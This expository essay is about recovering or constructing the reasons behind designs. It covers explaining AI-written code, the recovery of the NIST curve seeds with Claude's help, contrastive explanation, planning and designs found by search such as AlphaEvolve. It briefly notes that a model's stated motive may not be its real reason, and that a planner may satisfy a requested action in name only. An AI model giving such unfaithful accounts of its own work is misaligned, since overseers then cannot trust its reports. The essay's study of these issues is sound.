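### Explaining code that an AI model wrote

When an AI model writes code, many of the choices in it may have no human reasons to recover. In *Abductive Vibe Coding*, Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026) propose a way to construct a rationale for such code after it is finished. "Vibe coding" is a popular term for having AI models generate software. "Abductive" refers to reasoning by forming hypotheses, an idea they take from the philosopher C. S. Peirce. They assume that the AI agent explaining the code is entirely untrustworthy, so they treat everything it proposes as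 a guess.

The agent starts with the claim that the code is an adequate solution to the user's problem. It breaks this into smaller claims that would together make the first one true, then breaks those down in turn, until each remaining claim seems specific enough to check. Other programs then test, where they can, whether each group of smaller claims implies the larger one and whether individual claims are true of the code. Anything they can't confirm goes on a checklist for the user, and if every item on it is true, the code is adequate.

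In their example, a financial firm wants a program that flags accounts for possible money laundering. The program must give each account a risk score, decide whether to flag it, send it for human review or pass it, and list its reasons without accusing the client of anything. An automated check can confirm that a higher score never leads to a milder decision and that the code can print only seven reasons. The user then reads those seven sentences to see whether any sounds accusatory. It is harder for her to judge whether the scoring follows good practice in the field. Minor risk factors add 1 point, medium ones 3 and serious ones 6, and the program sends an account for review at 4 points and flags it at 8.

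This is more useful than a paragraph assuring the user that the code is fine, because it shows her which assumptions she has to check. It also makes no claim about how the code came to be written. But the rationale is an argument that the code is adequate, and many different programs could be adequate. A transaction with a high-risk country adds 6 points, which is enough on its own to trigger a review. If it added 8, that transaction alone would flag the account, unless mitigating circumstances lowered the score. The sample rationale includes the claim that the chosen weights are appropriate, but it has no foil, since it gives no reason why 6 is better than 8. The user could ask the agent for that comparison too, and she would get another set of hypotheses to check.

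The method might still have prevented the mistake with cache C. Suppose an engineer replaces A with C after the company buys bigger servers, and asks an agent for a rationale for the new version. If the agent has information showing that the company sells the product, its checklist could include "C's licence allows resale". The engineer would then read the licence and discover the problem, even if the original team had left no notes. Murphy and colleagues are still building their system and have not yet evaluated it.

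### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Sometimes people can recover what actually happened even though the written record is missing and the person responsible has misremembered it. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves for use in cryptography. They became very widely used, for example in the certificates that show a browser it has reached the right website. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, the curves that people worried about have the form

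y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

where p is a large prime number. As far as anyone knows, the encryption is secure for nearly every value of b. The worry was that someone might have chosen a value for which it is not.

The designers derived b from a 20-byte number called a seed, rather than choosing it directly. They put the seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a fixed way, so anyone can repeat this step and confirm that b came from the seed. But the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA) with "no explanation or justification", according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). If the agency had secretly known how to break a small class of curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a curve in that class. People had some grounds for suspicion, since the NSA had put a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator.

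In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA where the seeds had come from. Solinas replied that he had made them by hashing a humorous English message but could no longer remember the exact words. He thought it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in 2023. Later that year Filippo Valsorda, who works on cryptographic software, offered a bounty to anyone who could find the origin of the seeds.

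Researchers at Anthropic claimed the bounty on the NIST elliptic curve seeds in October 2026, after solving the problem with the company's AI model, Claude. The seeds had come from a program, not from an English message. The program read the time from a computer's clock, used it to start an ordinary random number generator called drand48, and tried the output 20 bytes at a time until it found a seed that gave a valid curve. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, came from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and was the 1,842nd the program tried. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the answer by writing his own version of the program.

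Solinas gave a specific account of his own work, and it was wrong. Cook concludes that he had acted in good faith and that his memory had faded. Teams that plan to ask the original designer when a question comes up could get a similarly mistaken answer.

The discovery weakened the suspicion by limiting how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Even if the agency could have pretended that its program started at any of them, and then picked any of the first 16 suitable seeds from that run, it would have had only about a billion (2³⁰) options. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weak curve that relied on about 2⁷⁰ choices, roughly a trillion times as many. Valsorda regards that technique as completely ruled out. In principle, a billion choices would still be enough to find a weakness that affects one curve in a billion.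 But the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes had argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have exploited a weakness that all other researchers had missed for so long.

None of this gives a reason to prefer the published seeds. P-256 has this seed rather than one from a run that started a second later because of when the program started, which explains the choice but doesn't justify it. It is also unclear why the program produced about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. In the run that led to P-256, the 876th seed was valid too, and nobody knows why the agency skipped it. Valsorda considered a software bug, and a further check that used up some of the random numbers, but found no explanation that fitted well. He allowed for 16 seeds per run partly to cover this discrepancy.

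The seeds are also a counterexample to the view that readers need only the justification. Before October 2026, cryptographers had a good justification for using these curves, because 25 years of research had found no weakness in them. Valsorda says practitioners had no serious concerns. But non-specialists remained suspicious, and Cook thinks this held back adoption. Their suspicion was about the NSA's operative reasons, so evidence that the curves were good could not fully answer it. Once the history was known, Valsorda even recommended the NIST curves over Curve25519, a popular rival designed by Bernstein. A polished, rational-looking document from the NSA would probably not have had that effect, since people who distrust a designer also distrust the designer's account.

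Researchers could recover an unrecorded procedure from 1997, while no tool could recover the lead engineer's reason for dropping cache C, because the result of the first decision reveals much more than the result of the second. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong guess about the procedure has practically no chance of reproducing even one seed, and the researchers could test every guess against the published numbers. The choice of one cache out of three carries less than two bits of information, and a team would have installed cache A whether it rejected C for its memory use or for its licence.

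## The case for testing alternatives instead of remembering them

An engineer who wants to know how cache C would affect the product can install it and measure the result, without asking why the team rejected it. On this view, a useful answer to "why A rather than C?" describes how the outcome depends on the choice. That is a fact about the caches and servers, regardless of what the designers were thinking.

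Testing has advantages over even a careful record. If the team's figure for B's delay was wrong, a faithful record would preserve the error, while a new measurement would correct it. An engineer can also test options the team never discussed, such as running without a cache. And she doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory, which misled Jerry Solinas about the NIST seeds.

### Equations and interventions

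Miller makes the idea precise with *structural causal models*, which consist of variables and equations. *Exogenous* variables get their values from outside the model. Each *endogenous* variable has an equation that calculates its value from other variables. In the cache example, the server budget and the caches' source code are exogenous. The memory limit, each cache's delay and memory use, and the choice itself are endogenous. The equation for the choice is the team's written rule, which selects the cache with the shortest delay among those that fit within the limit. A program that scores candidates by a rule like this is an *evaluator*.

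An *intervention* sets a variable to a new value, whatever its own equation would have given, and recalculates everything that depends on it. Here is what happens when an engineer intervenes on the memory limit and leaves everything else alone:

| Memory limit | Evaluator selects | Company could sell the product with |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 MB | Nothing | Nothing |
| 100 to 399 MB | B | B |
| 400 to 899 MB | A | A |
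| 900 MB or more | C | A |

Raising the limit from 512 to 900 MB makes the evaluator choose C, which confirms that memory kept C out. Lowering it below 400 MB makes the evaluator choose B, which shows that the choice of A also depended on the limit being high enough for A. Someone comparing A with B at 512 MB would mention only the delay, because both fit in memory.

Miller explains "why P rather than Q?" with a pair. The first half gives actual values of variables that helped to cause P, and the second gives different values of the same variables that would have helped to cause Q. Miller builds in Lipton's difference condition by requiring that no value appear in both halves. For example, the answer to "Why A rather than C?" is that the limit was 512 MB and would have had to be 900 MB for C to be chosen. C's delay of 15 ms can't be part of the answer because it would be the same in both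 halves.

The explanation also leaves out whatever the questioner already knows. An engineer who knows the limit but not C's size needs to hear only that C uses 900 MB and would have to use 512 MB or less. Some foils have no such explanation because no change to the variables would produce them. If someone asks why the evaluator didn't choose a cache that isn't on its list, the right reply is that the evaluator could not have chosen it.

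Someone can explain a contrast without being able to explain the plain fact, as with Lipton's choice of play. In Miller's example, a program labels pictures of insects and spiders using features such as their legs, eyes and wings. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings can explain why the program labelled it "bee" rather than "fly", since a fly has two wings, but can't fully explain why the program labelled it "bee".

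Miller calls all these questions *counterfactual* because they compare what happened with something that didn't. His *bi-factual* questions compare two things that both happened, like the earlier question of why one product uses A and its sister product uses B. Both products exist, so nobody has to build anything to answer it. If the sister product's servers can spare only 256 MB, the explanation is the pair of limits, 512 MB and 256 MB. The two teams may also have used different rules. Given the same three candidates and the same 512 MB limit, a team that wanted the smallest cache with a delay under 40 ms would choose B. Under Miller's general definition, the difference cited in an explanation can therefore be an equation instead of a number.

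Miller complains that many AI systems that answer "why not?" questions never use the difference between the two cases. Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, make a similar point with the example of a company that hires Alice and turns down Bob. Both candidates are qualified, and the difference is that Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on pure mathematics. If the company explained each decision separately, Bob would have to find that difference himself. An engineer who receives separate, complete test reports for A and C likewise has to find the difference between them.

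### The smallest change that gives another result

Logicians have developed a related definition for *classifiers*, programs that sort items into categories. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of explanation for a classifier's result. A "why?" explanation is a set of the item's features whose actual values guarantee the result, however the other features vary. A "why not?" or contrastive explanation is a set of features that would allow a different result if they alone could vary. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that a set with any feature removed is no longer an explanation.

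The evaluator for the caches has seven features: the limit, and the delay and memory use of each cache. Five of them can change the result without help from the others:

- the limit, as the table shows;
- A's memory use, because A would no longer fit if it needed more than 512 MB;
- A's delay, because B would win if A took longer than 35 ms;
- B's delay, because B would win if it took less than 20 ms;
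- C's memory use, because C would win if it needed 512 MB or less.

Each of the five is a contrastive explanation by itself. The list omits B's memory use because changing it would still leave B slower than A, and it omits C's delay because changing it would still leave C too big.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved that each kind of explanation determines the other. Every "why?" explanation is a *minimal hitting set* of the contrastive ones, meaning it contains at least one feature from each of them and nothing superfluous. The reverse also holds. Since each contrastive explanation here has only one feature, the evaluator has only one "why A?" explanation, which contains all five features. As long as those five numbers stay fixed, A fits, B is slower and C is too big, whatever the other two numbers are.

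The result changes if the licence becomes an eighth feature and the rule also requires that the company can resell the product. Reducing C's memory use is no longer enough to change the choice, so the contrastive explanation that contained only C's memory use now also includes C's licence. The other four contrastive explanations stay the same. There are now two "why A?" explanations. Both contain the limit, A's memory use, A's delay and B's delay, but one adds C's memory use and the other adds C's licence. Each includes one of the two reasons for rejecting C, and there are no logical grounds for preferring either.

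The theorem covers only the question "why A and not something else?". For a named foil, Ignatiev and colleagues suggest letting every feature vary so that the foil wins, then restoring the features to their actual values one by one, wherever the foil can still win. Using the written requirements, an engineer who wants C to win can restore everything except the limit. If she restores the limit early, C's memory use has to change instead. Both answers are correct, and which one she gets depends on the order in which she restores the features.

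A minimal set is not always the smallest one. In the version with the licence, the pair of C's memory use and C's licence is minimal, but B's delay alone is a smaller set. Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, look for the fewest changes and show that these can differ from the shortest reasons. Their classifier calls a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It calls a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. A large white bird with a pouch and webbed feet would need only two changes to count as a seagull, losing the pouch and being small. The shortest reason for calling something a seagull also includes a grey wing, which this bird wouldn't need. An engineer planning to switch to another option wants the fewest changes, since a short list of that option's merits may include some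 that make no difference to her.

Counting features also ignores the size of each change, so raising the limit to 900 MB counts the same as raising it to 9,000 MB. Work on optimisation instead measures how far the inputs move. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) applies this to electricity networks, looking for the smallest change to the inputs that gives the solution the user expected. The analyst has to specify which inputs may change, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) separates cases where only the objective can change from cases where only the constraints can. The cache team can buy more memory but can't make someone else's cache smaller, so the smallest change it can make that leads to C is an extra 388 MB.

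How much B's delay must fall also depends on how well B must compare with A. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (2024) distinguishes three standards. The *weak* standard requires only that B be one of the best options, so B could tie with A at exactly 20 ms. The *strong* standard requires every best option to be one the user prefers, so B would have to be faster than 20 ms. The *relative* standard requires only that B come close enough to A, so a team that would accept a delay 50% longer than A's could switch to B at 30 ms.

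### When two reasons are each enough

A simple way to test whether something caused a result is to check whether the result would have happened without it. This test gives the wrong answer when C has two faults that would each rule it out. If C had needed only 400 MB, the company still couldn't have used it, because of the licence. If the licence had allowed resale, C still wouldn't have fitted. Someone who applied the test to each fault in turn would therefore conclude that neither kept C out.

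Miller avoids this mistake by using computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition, under which several facts can together form one cause. In Miller's example, a program compares its own label for a picture with a label added by a person, and passes the picture unless the two conflict. The program labels a seven-legged spider "unknown" because it matches no known animal, and nobody has added a label. Giving the spider its eighth leg would not alone make the picture fail, and neither would adding a label. The picture fails only if both change and the labels conflict, so the missing leg and the missing label together cause the picture to pass.

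By the same definition, the cause of C's exclusion is its memory use and its licence together. This is the right answer for an engineer who wants to switch to C, because she has to deal with both. But it doesn't show which reason the team acted on. Suppose the lead engineer dropped C on the first day because of its licence. The licence would still fail the simple test, because the team would later have rejected C for its memory use. To distinguish this history from one where nobody read the licence, a model would need variables for who read what and when, and nobody can find their values by testing caches.

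### A criterion the evaluator lacks

The evaluator in the original story contains only delays and memory figures. With a limit of 900 MB, it selects C whether the licence allows resale or forbids it, so no intervention on the evaluator could reveal that the licence matters. This is why the last row of the table has different entries for the evaluator and the company. Installing C in the real product wouldn't reveal this either, because the product would run well. Repeating the test would only make the 5 ms saving look more certain.

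Adding the licence to the evaluator is easy once somebody thinks of it, and a test result can prompt the right person to do so. When the evaluator selects C, a colleague who knows about the licence may object that the company can't sell it. If that colleague has left and nobody recorded the reason, the test will still clearly favour C, and choosing it would be a costly mistake.

### Forcing the alternative into a plan

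Researchers in automated planning have tried this approach on a larger scale. A planning program finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as moving pallets to the right shelves in a warehouse. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) first showed plans to 15 people and collected 168 questions about them. About 90% were contrastive questions about a particular decision. People most often asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out.

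The researchers then built a system that answers such a question by turning the foil into a constraint. It adds the constraint to the planning problem, runs the same planner again, checks that the new plan also solves the original problem, and shows the two plans side by side. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation methods for robots, notes that the method doesn't depend on what the plan is about.

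In one example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, share a warehouse. Tom prepares a shelf 8 minutes into the plan, although Jerry won't deliver a pallet there until the end. A user asks why Tom doesn't prepare it at least 8 minutes later. The system forces the delay, and in the new plan Tom is still blocking the shelf when Jerry needs to reach it. The job takes 7.5 minutes longer, and Tom does nothing else useful with the extra time. This is a good answer, and the planner produced it without any record of why it had chosen the earlier time.

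Krarup and colleagues also generated 840 questions at random for 12 planning problems. The planner found a plan containing the foil for all but 86 of them in the time allowed, usually three minutes. For each problem, the median extra planning time was under 4 seconds. On the harder problems, many of the forced plans were better than the originals, and one replacement action cut a plan's duration by about a third. This happened because the planner had not found the best plan at first, and the constraint happened to narrow its search helpfully. In those cases there was no good reason for P rather than Q, and an explanation defending the original plan would have been misleading.

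In a second study, 20 volunteers used the system to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw the two plans with their differences highlighted and the costs shown, and the other half saw only the plans. The first group typically somewhat agreed that the explanations were satisfying, while the second group was typically neutral. This supports Miller's view that people want the difference and not just two full accounts, though the groups were small and the study measured satisfaction rather than understanding. Even in the first group, some people wanted more than a comparison, including one who expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

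Users can repeat the process, adding constraints until they get a plan they like. Krarup and colleagues note that this lets people satisfy preferences that are missing from the model. A warehouse manager who dislikes a plan for an unstated reason can keep ruling out actions until the reason no longer applies. But she has to know her own reason, and the method doesn't help with the preferences of a manager who has left.

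### Building a fair alternative

An alternative that fails a test may not be a bad one. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2026) applies the same method to systems that combine separate steps with continuous change, such as a car's speed. No procedure can decide, for every such problem, whether it has a solution, so when the planner finds no plan containing the foil, the user can't tell whether none exists or the planner failed to find it. Sarwar's system tries to prove that there is no plan within set bounds. Engineers face the same difficulty but have no such proof. If the product crashes with C installed, the fault may lie in C or in the hour of work someone did to connect it.

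A test can also include an alternative in name without trying it properly. Krarup and colleagues warn that a planner may include the action a user asked for and then immediately undo it, so that it contributes nothing. A developer who likes A might likewise spend a week tuning A and then install C with its default settings. The comparison would be accurate for those two configurations, but unfair because C was never tuned.

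The most obvious limit on testing alternatives is the work of building them. Swapping one cache for another may take an afternoon, but nobody will build a second bridge to find out why the engineers chose steel. Even in software, the number of alternatives grows quickly. If a product rests on ten decisions with three options each, changing one decision at a time requires building 20 alternatives, while testing every combination requires 59,048. Changing one at a time would miss any option that works only after another change, as C works only with bigger servers.

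Testing is much more practical on a model. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation for the decisions of classifiers trained on six datasets. A single decision often took hundreds of queries, but the computer could answer them all in seconds. In one dataset, a decision had 67 contrastive explanations on average, so even when testing is quick, somebody has to choose which results are worth reading. The results also describe only the model, so if the model of the servers is wrong, the answers will be wrong too.

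### Knowing which alternatives to try

Before an engineer can test an alternative, she has to think of it. Some programs contain a list of their own alternatives. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) deals with software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. An action counts as a valid foil if the agent could have started with it at the point where it made its actual choice. In one example, an agent that is getting coffee fetches its own card instead of someone else's. The explanation cites the agent's belief about its own card and its preference for using it. If the user names no foil, the system combines the explanations for all the valid ones. Design teams rarely lay out their choices like this, and an engineer who has no record of the design also has no list of the options the team considered.

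The questioner may also have a foil in mind without mentioning it. According to *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), people work out the intended foil mainly from what they think the questioner expected to happen. Language models didn't follow this pattern, and they differed from one another. An engineer who asks an AI agent "why did you use this cache?" may therefore get a careful comparison with the wrong alternative. She can avoid this by naming the alternative she has in mind.

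### Tests made after conditions have changed

Suppose an engineer tests C two years after the decision and finds that the current version needs only 450 MB, which is within the old limit, and is faster than A. That is good evidence about what to do now, at least if the licence has changed too. It is not fair evidence that the team made a mistake, because the version they had needed 900 MB. To judge the original decision by testing, she would need the old version of C and servers like the old ones, and the supplier may no longer offer either.

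The same caution applies to results that were correct when obtained. Krarup and colleagues say that constraints that produce a satisfactory plan for one starting point and goal may not do so for another. Similarly, if A beat B in a test under last year's traffic, it may not do so under this year's. Anyone who relies on testing therefore has to repeat the tests or record their conditions, and recording them brings back some of the work that testing was supposed to avoid.

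The engineer may also want to know why the evaluator chose A two years ago but would choose C today, which is one of Miller's bi-factual questions. The answer is that C's memory use fell from 900 MB to 450 MB. She can measure today's figure herself, but she can get the old one only if somebody kept a record of it or kept the old software.

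## What designs found by search leave in place of reasons

A *search-found design* is the best-scoring candidate from an automated search, in which a program generates candidates and an evaluator scores them. Often nobody has thought about the design's individual parts, and the search can't leave a designer's reasons for them. It can leave a log of each candidate's measurements with almost no extra work, because it has to measure every candidate anyway.

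### How a search works and what it can log

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, which may be random. It scores them, favours the high scorers as parents, and makes new candidates by changing one parent at random or combining two. Then it scores the new candidates and repeats the process. In newer systems, a language model writes the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which an evaluator, which the user typically provides, measures the results.

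Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out one round of the process:

1. The system draws a parent program and a few other programs from a database.
2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the evaluator on the new program.
5. It stores the new program and its results in the database.

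*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collects logs from 121 runs of four systems of this kind. The logs contain 10,672 different programs, each with its full code, score, parents, error messages and the prompt given to the model. Only 1,708 count as explicitly rejected, all from one system. The other three systems archived every program, and weak ones stayed in the archive while the search built on others.

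Some logs also contain a written motive for each change. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, a language model has to improve a program that classifies images. It writes that the current network is small and that more capacity would help, and then gives its edits. It wrote this before anyone had run them, so the motive is a prediction and can't explain why an edit scored well. (Whether it is even the model's real reason for proposing the edit is a separate question.)

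Written reasons can also go out of date. AlphaEvolve took 15 mutations to produce one program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. In the program's comments, a recommendation to start from smaller values is followed by one to increase them slightly, and the code below multiplies them by 0.2. The second comment may be left over from an earlier version.

### What engineers worked out afterwards

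*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an early search of this kind from the 1990s. Thompson wanted a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without using a clock. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip. The search tested 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, at five seconds per test, and took two to three weeks. He saved data for later analysis and published the best and average scores over the whole run and photographs of the best circuit's output at several stages.

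The final circuit worked almost perfectly, but nobody knew how. To find the parts that mattered, Thompson wrote a program that fixed randomly chosen cells at a constant value, one after another, and undid the change whenever performance fell. Some cells affected performance even though no chain of connections led from them to the output.

Later analysts traced the run back to the first circuit that responded to frequency and compared it with its immediate ancestor, which did not. The two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input that it didn't use. The search history let the analysts narrow the change that mattered to a single step, but parts of the final circuit's workings remained unknown.

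The engineers who evolved an antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which launched three small satellites in 2006, had less need to revisit earlier decisions because they could rerun their search. Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two evolutionary algorithms, and the best antenna from each outperformed one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand. When a change of orbit altered the requirements, the team adjusted the algorithms, mostly by changing how they scored candidates, and ran them again. Within a month it had built and tested two new prototypes, as Tech Briefs reports, and one of the new designs flew. NASA's summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, covers the winning antennas but not the losing candidates.

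More recent searches have produced radio chips whose workings engineers find hard to explain. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (2024) describes a method that produces a design in minutes, using a neural network to predict how a layout will behave. Most rejected layouts therefore have only a predicted score. The researchers built just a handful of chips, and these prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes an article in which Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton engineer behind this work, compared one amplifier's layout to a QR code.

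AlphaEvolve's best-known engineering result is much easier to read. Google's scheduler, Borg, has to decide which machine should run each job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve found the formula

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Machine X has 4 cores and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine Y has 20 cores and 16 GB free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.5 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to X, although Y has more room. The two ratios have their smallest sum when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly. That makes it less likely that a machine runs out of memory while many of its cores sit idle.

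Google put the formula into use across all its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. The database stored the losing formulas too, but Novikov and colleagues print only the winner. The one rejected alternative they discuss is a different method, deep reinforcement learning. They wrote an ordinary design rationale for this choice themselves, saying that they preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

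Other results are less transparent. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, describes a circuit from AlphaEvolve as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Future engineers may well mistake such a design for an error and be tempted to correct it.

### Is the score the whole reason?

If someone asks why a search chose program A rather than program B, "A scored higher" is a complete and unusually trustworthy answer. The selection rule is a few lines of code, so there is no hidden motive or faulty memory to worry about. The score decided the choice, and it meets Lipton's difference condition because B had no score as high. Human records rarely come close to this. Sun and colleagues found that developers seldom write down the alternatives to a code change, while a search can log every candidate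 it tries.

A's higher score is the whole reason the search selected it. People who find this answer unsatisfying usually want to know why A scored higher, why anyone chose that way of scoring, or whether something better was missing from the candidates. They can't answer any of these questions from a log that contains only programs and scores. An engineer who has to change the design needs to know more than how the search selected it.

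A higher score may not mean a better design. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs that had improved on a programming contest's public tests and rescored them on its private tests. On one problem, a system's public score rose, but its rating on the private tests fell by 1,610 points. Another system gained 1,606 points on the same problem.

### What a log can and can't restore

The most obvious loss is a record of which feature made the winning design better. Comparing a winner with its parent narrows the possibilities, but most edits change several things. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted edits into nine types, and 67% of the edits belonged to at least two. In one search, the task was to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three was as large as possible. A single edit deleted the program's entire final phase and changed several numerical settings, and the score rose by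 0.067. The log contains each change and the total gain, but not how much each change contributed. In another run, the score jumped by 9,248 when the model merely moved a definition higher up in the file, presumably because the parent program hadn't compiled. Readers could confirm that from the error messages in a full log, but not from a list of scores.

Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, point out that most searches save programs and scores without recording which edits changed which measurements. Their system does record this. For a parent program p and its child p′, it stores

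C = {n : p[n] ≠ p′[n]} and Δ = μ(p′) − μ(p).

C is the set of named parts whose code differs, and Δ is the change in each measurement μ that the evaluator reports. If C has only one member, a reader knows which part caused the change, at least in that program, but if it has three, someone still has to run tests to separate their effects.

A full log makes such tests easy because it contains the code of every candidate and the means to run the evaluator again. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and let an optimiser adjust only their numerical settings, with 24 evaluations for each. They compared 15 of these tuned programs with the best one the original run eventually found. Thirteen equalled or beat it, so in those cases the later structural changes were not needed to reach the original run's best score. Luck is also often part of the reason for having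 one program rather than a similar one. When the researchers gave a model the same prompts that had led to 36 record-setting programs, it almost never wrote the same program again, although the new programs typically recovered about three-quarters of the original score.

The second loss is the reason for the objective. Thompson's evaluator multiplied the circuit's outputs for the two tones by constants that differ by less than 1%. Thompson explains that with equal constants, a useless circuit that connected the input to the output scored slightly above zero, and the search could not get past it. An engineer who inherited the code without this explanation might set both constants to 1. Thompson also reports that earlier experiments failed because the evaluator checked only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold. A log of the successful run would contain the constants but neither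 explanation.

According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding objectives that guided the system towards valid solutions. Each objective they abandoned was also a rejected alternative, but the log of the final search would not include it.

A third loss concerns criteria outside the objective. Lin and colleagues ran searches for programs that rank documents, and at first scored them only on ranking quality. Their system found better programs than an existing system did, but these used 71,800 tokens per query instead of 53,700. The score did not reflect this difference. Because the evaluator also measured tokens, the researchers could see the problem and add token use to the objective. The log could not have revealed a problem with a criterion that nobody measured, such as the licence of cache C. Similarly,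 Thompson tested his candidates on a single chip. The final circuit worked less well on another chip of the same model, and the frequencies it could distinguish shifted with the temperature.

Logs are most useful for showing when a rejected option would win, provided they keep the raw measurements. If a search had compared the three caches and logged each one's delay and memory use, an engineer could apply a higher memory limit to the old figures and see which cache wins. If the evaluator had given every oversized cache a zero and the log kept only that score, she would have to measure C again. Even when a log keeps every measurement, it may not include the best design for a new objective, because a search mostly tries candidates that suit the old one. That is a good reason to run the search again, as the NASA team did.

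A full log also contains every failed attempt, but the searches that Pelleriti and colleagues studied mostly failed to use this information. Across the runs, about 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines that an earlier edit in the same line of descent had deleted. People also struggle with the volume of information. In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) showed eight engineers and researchers a log of 50 programs. One complained that "there is lots of information, but none of it helps me understand". Two found the short written descriptions of each edit the most helpful part.

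A summary of failures can also discourage people from trying a good idea. *EvoMaestro* describes how one co-author used the system for a week to improve a program that routes traffic in a computing cluster. According to a language model's summary, programs that kept searching until a time limit had largely failed. He noticed that the best program used no more than 20 of the 50 seconds allowed. He told the model to make it search until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. The earlier attempts had failed, but the idea worked in a better program, so a useful warning would have to include why those attempts failed.

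Finally, a search's log contains only the candidates that the search generated. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. The best codes that the language-model search found after 213,000 evaluations could protect 704 quantum bits, added up over eight grid sizes. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm averaged 1,037 after 14,000 evaluations. But the language-model search found codes with better verified protection against errors, which the researchers had not asked the other algorithm to improve. Each search missed good codes that the other found, and someone reading only one log would not have known about them.

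Still, a full log has one advantage over a team's notes. If an option is missing from the log, the search never tried it, whereas a team may have considered an option without writing it down.

| What is missing | Does a full log restore it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The feature that made the difference | Partly | Changing one feature at a time and running the evaluator again |
| Why people chose the objective | No | An explanation from the people who chose it |
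| Criteria outside the objective | Only if the evaluator measured them anyway | Someone who knows that the criterion matters |
| When a rejected option would win | Yes, for conditions that the evaluator measured | A new search if the objective changes a lot |
| Warnings about failed routes | It has the failures, but often not their causes | Someone to investigate and summarise them |
| Candidates the search never generated | No, but it shows that they are absent | A different search |

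### What EU law will ask for

The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to keep technical documentation. This duty would not normally cover an antenna, but it would cover software that ranks job applicants, which a company could design by search. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

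According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, providers' documentation must describe "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters. It must also describe any trade-offs they made to comply with the Act's other requirements, explain why their performance metrics are appropriate, and include test logs and signed, dated test reports.

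The annex does not require a record of rejected alternatives. It also leaves "rationale" undefined, so it isn't clear whether a justification written afterwards would be enough. A search log would help a provider describe the development process and the tests, but it would not explain why the metrics are appropriate, and the provider would probably need further tests to establish which parameters matter.

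For a search-found design, the natural reading is that the key design choices are the ones people made, such as the objective, the data and the decision to accept the winner. A company with a search-found rule for ranking applicants could truthfully write something like this (the details are invented):

> We scored each rule on how well it matched recruiters' past shortlists, with a penalty for treating men and women differently. We added the penalty because an early run without it favoured men. An automatic search generated 4,000 rules, and we chose the one with the highest score on data that the search had not used. No person chose its individual terms. After choosing the rule, we found that removing the term "years since last job" lowered its score from 0.81 to 0.74. We don't know why the search introduced this term. Every rule used the same 30 answers from the application form, and we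 did not consider other information.

The company could not truthfully write "we included years since last job because it identifies suitable applicants". Even if that claim were true, it would at best be a justifying reason, and nobody at the company acted on it. The honest version also makes it easier to notice what nobody checked. A regulator reading it might ask, for example, whether the term penalises people who stopped work because of illness.

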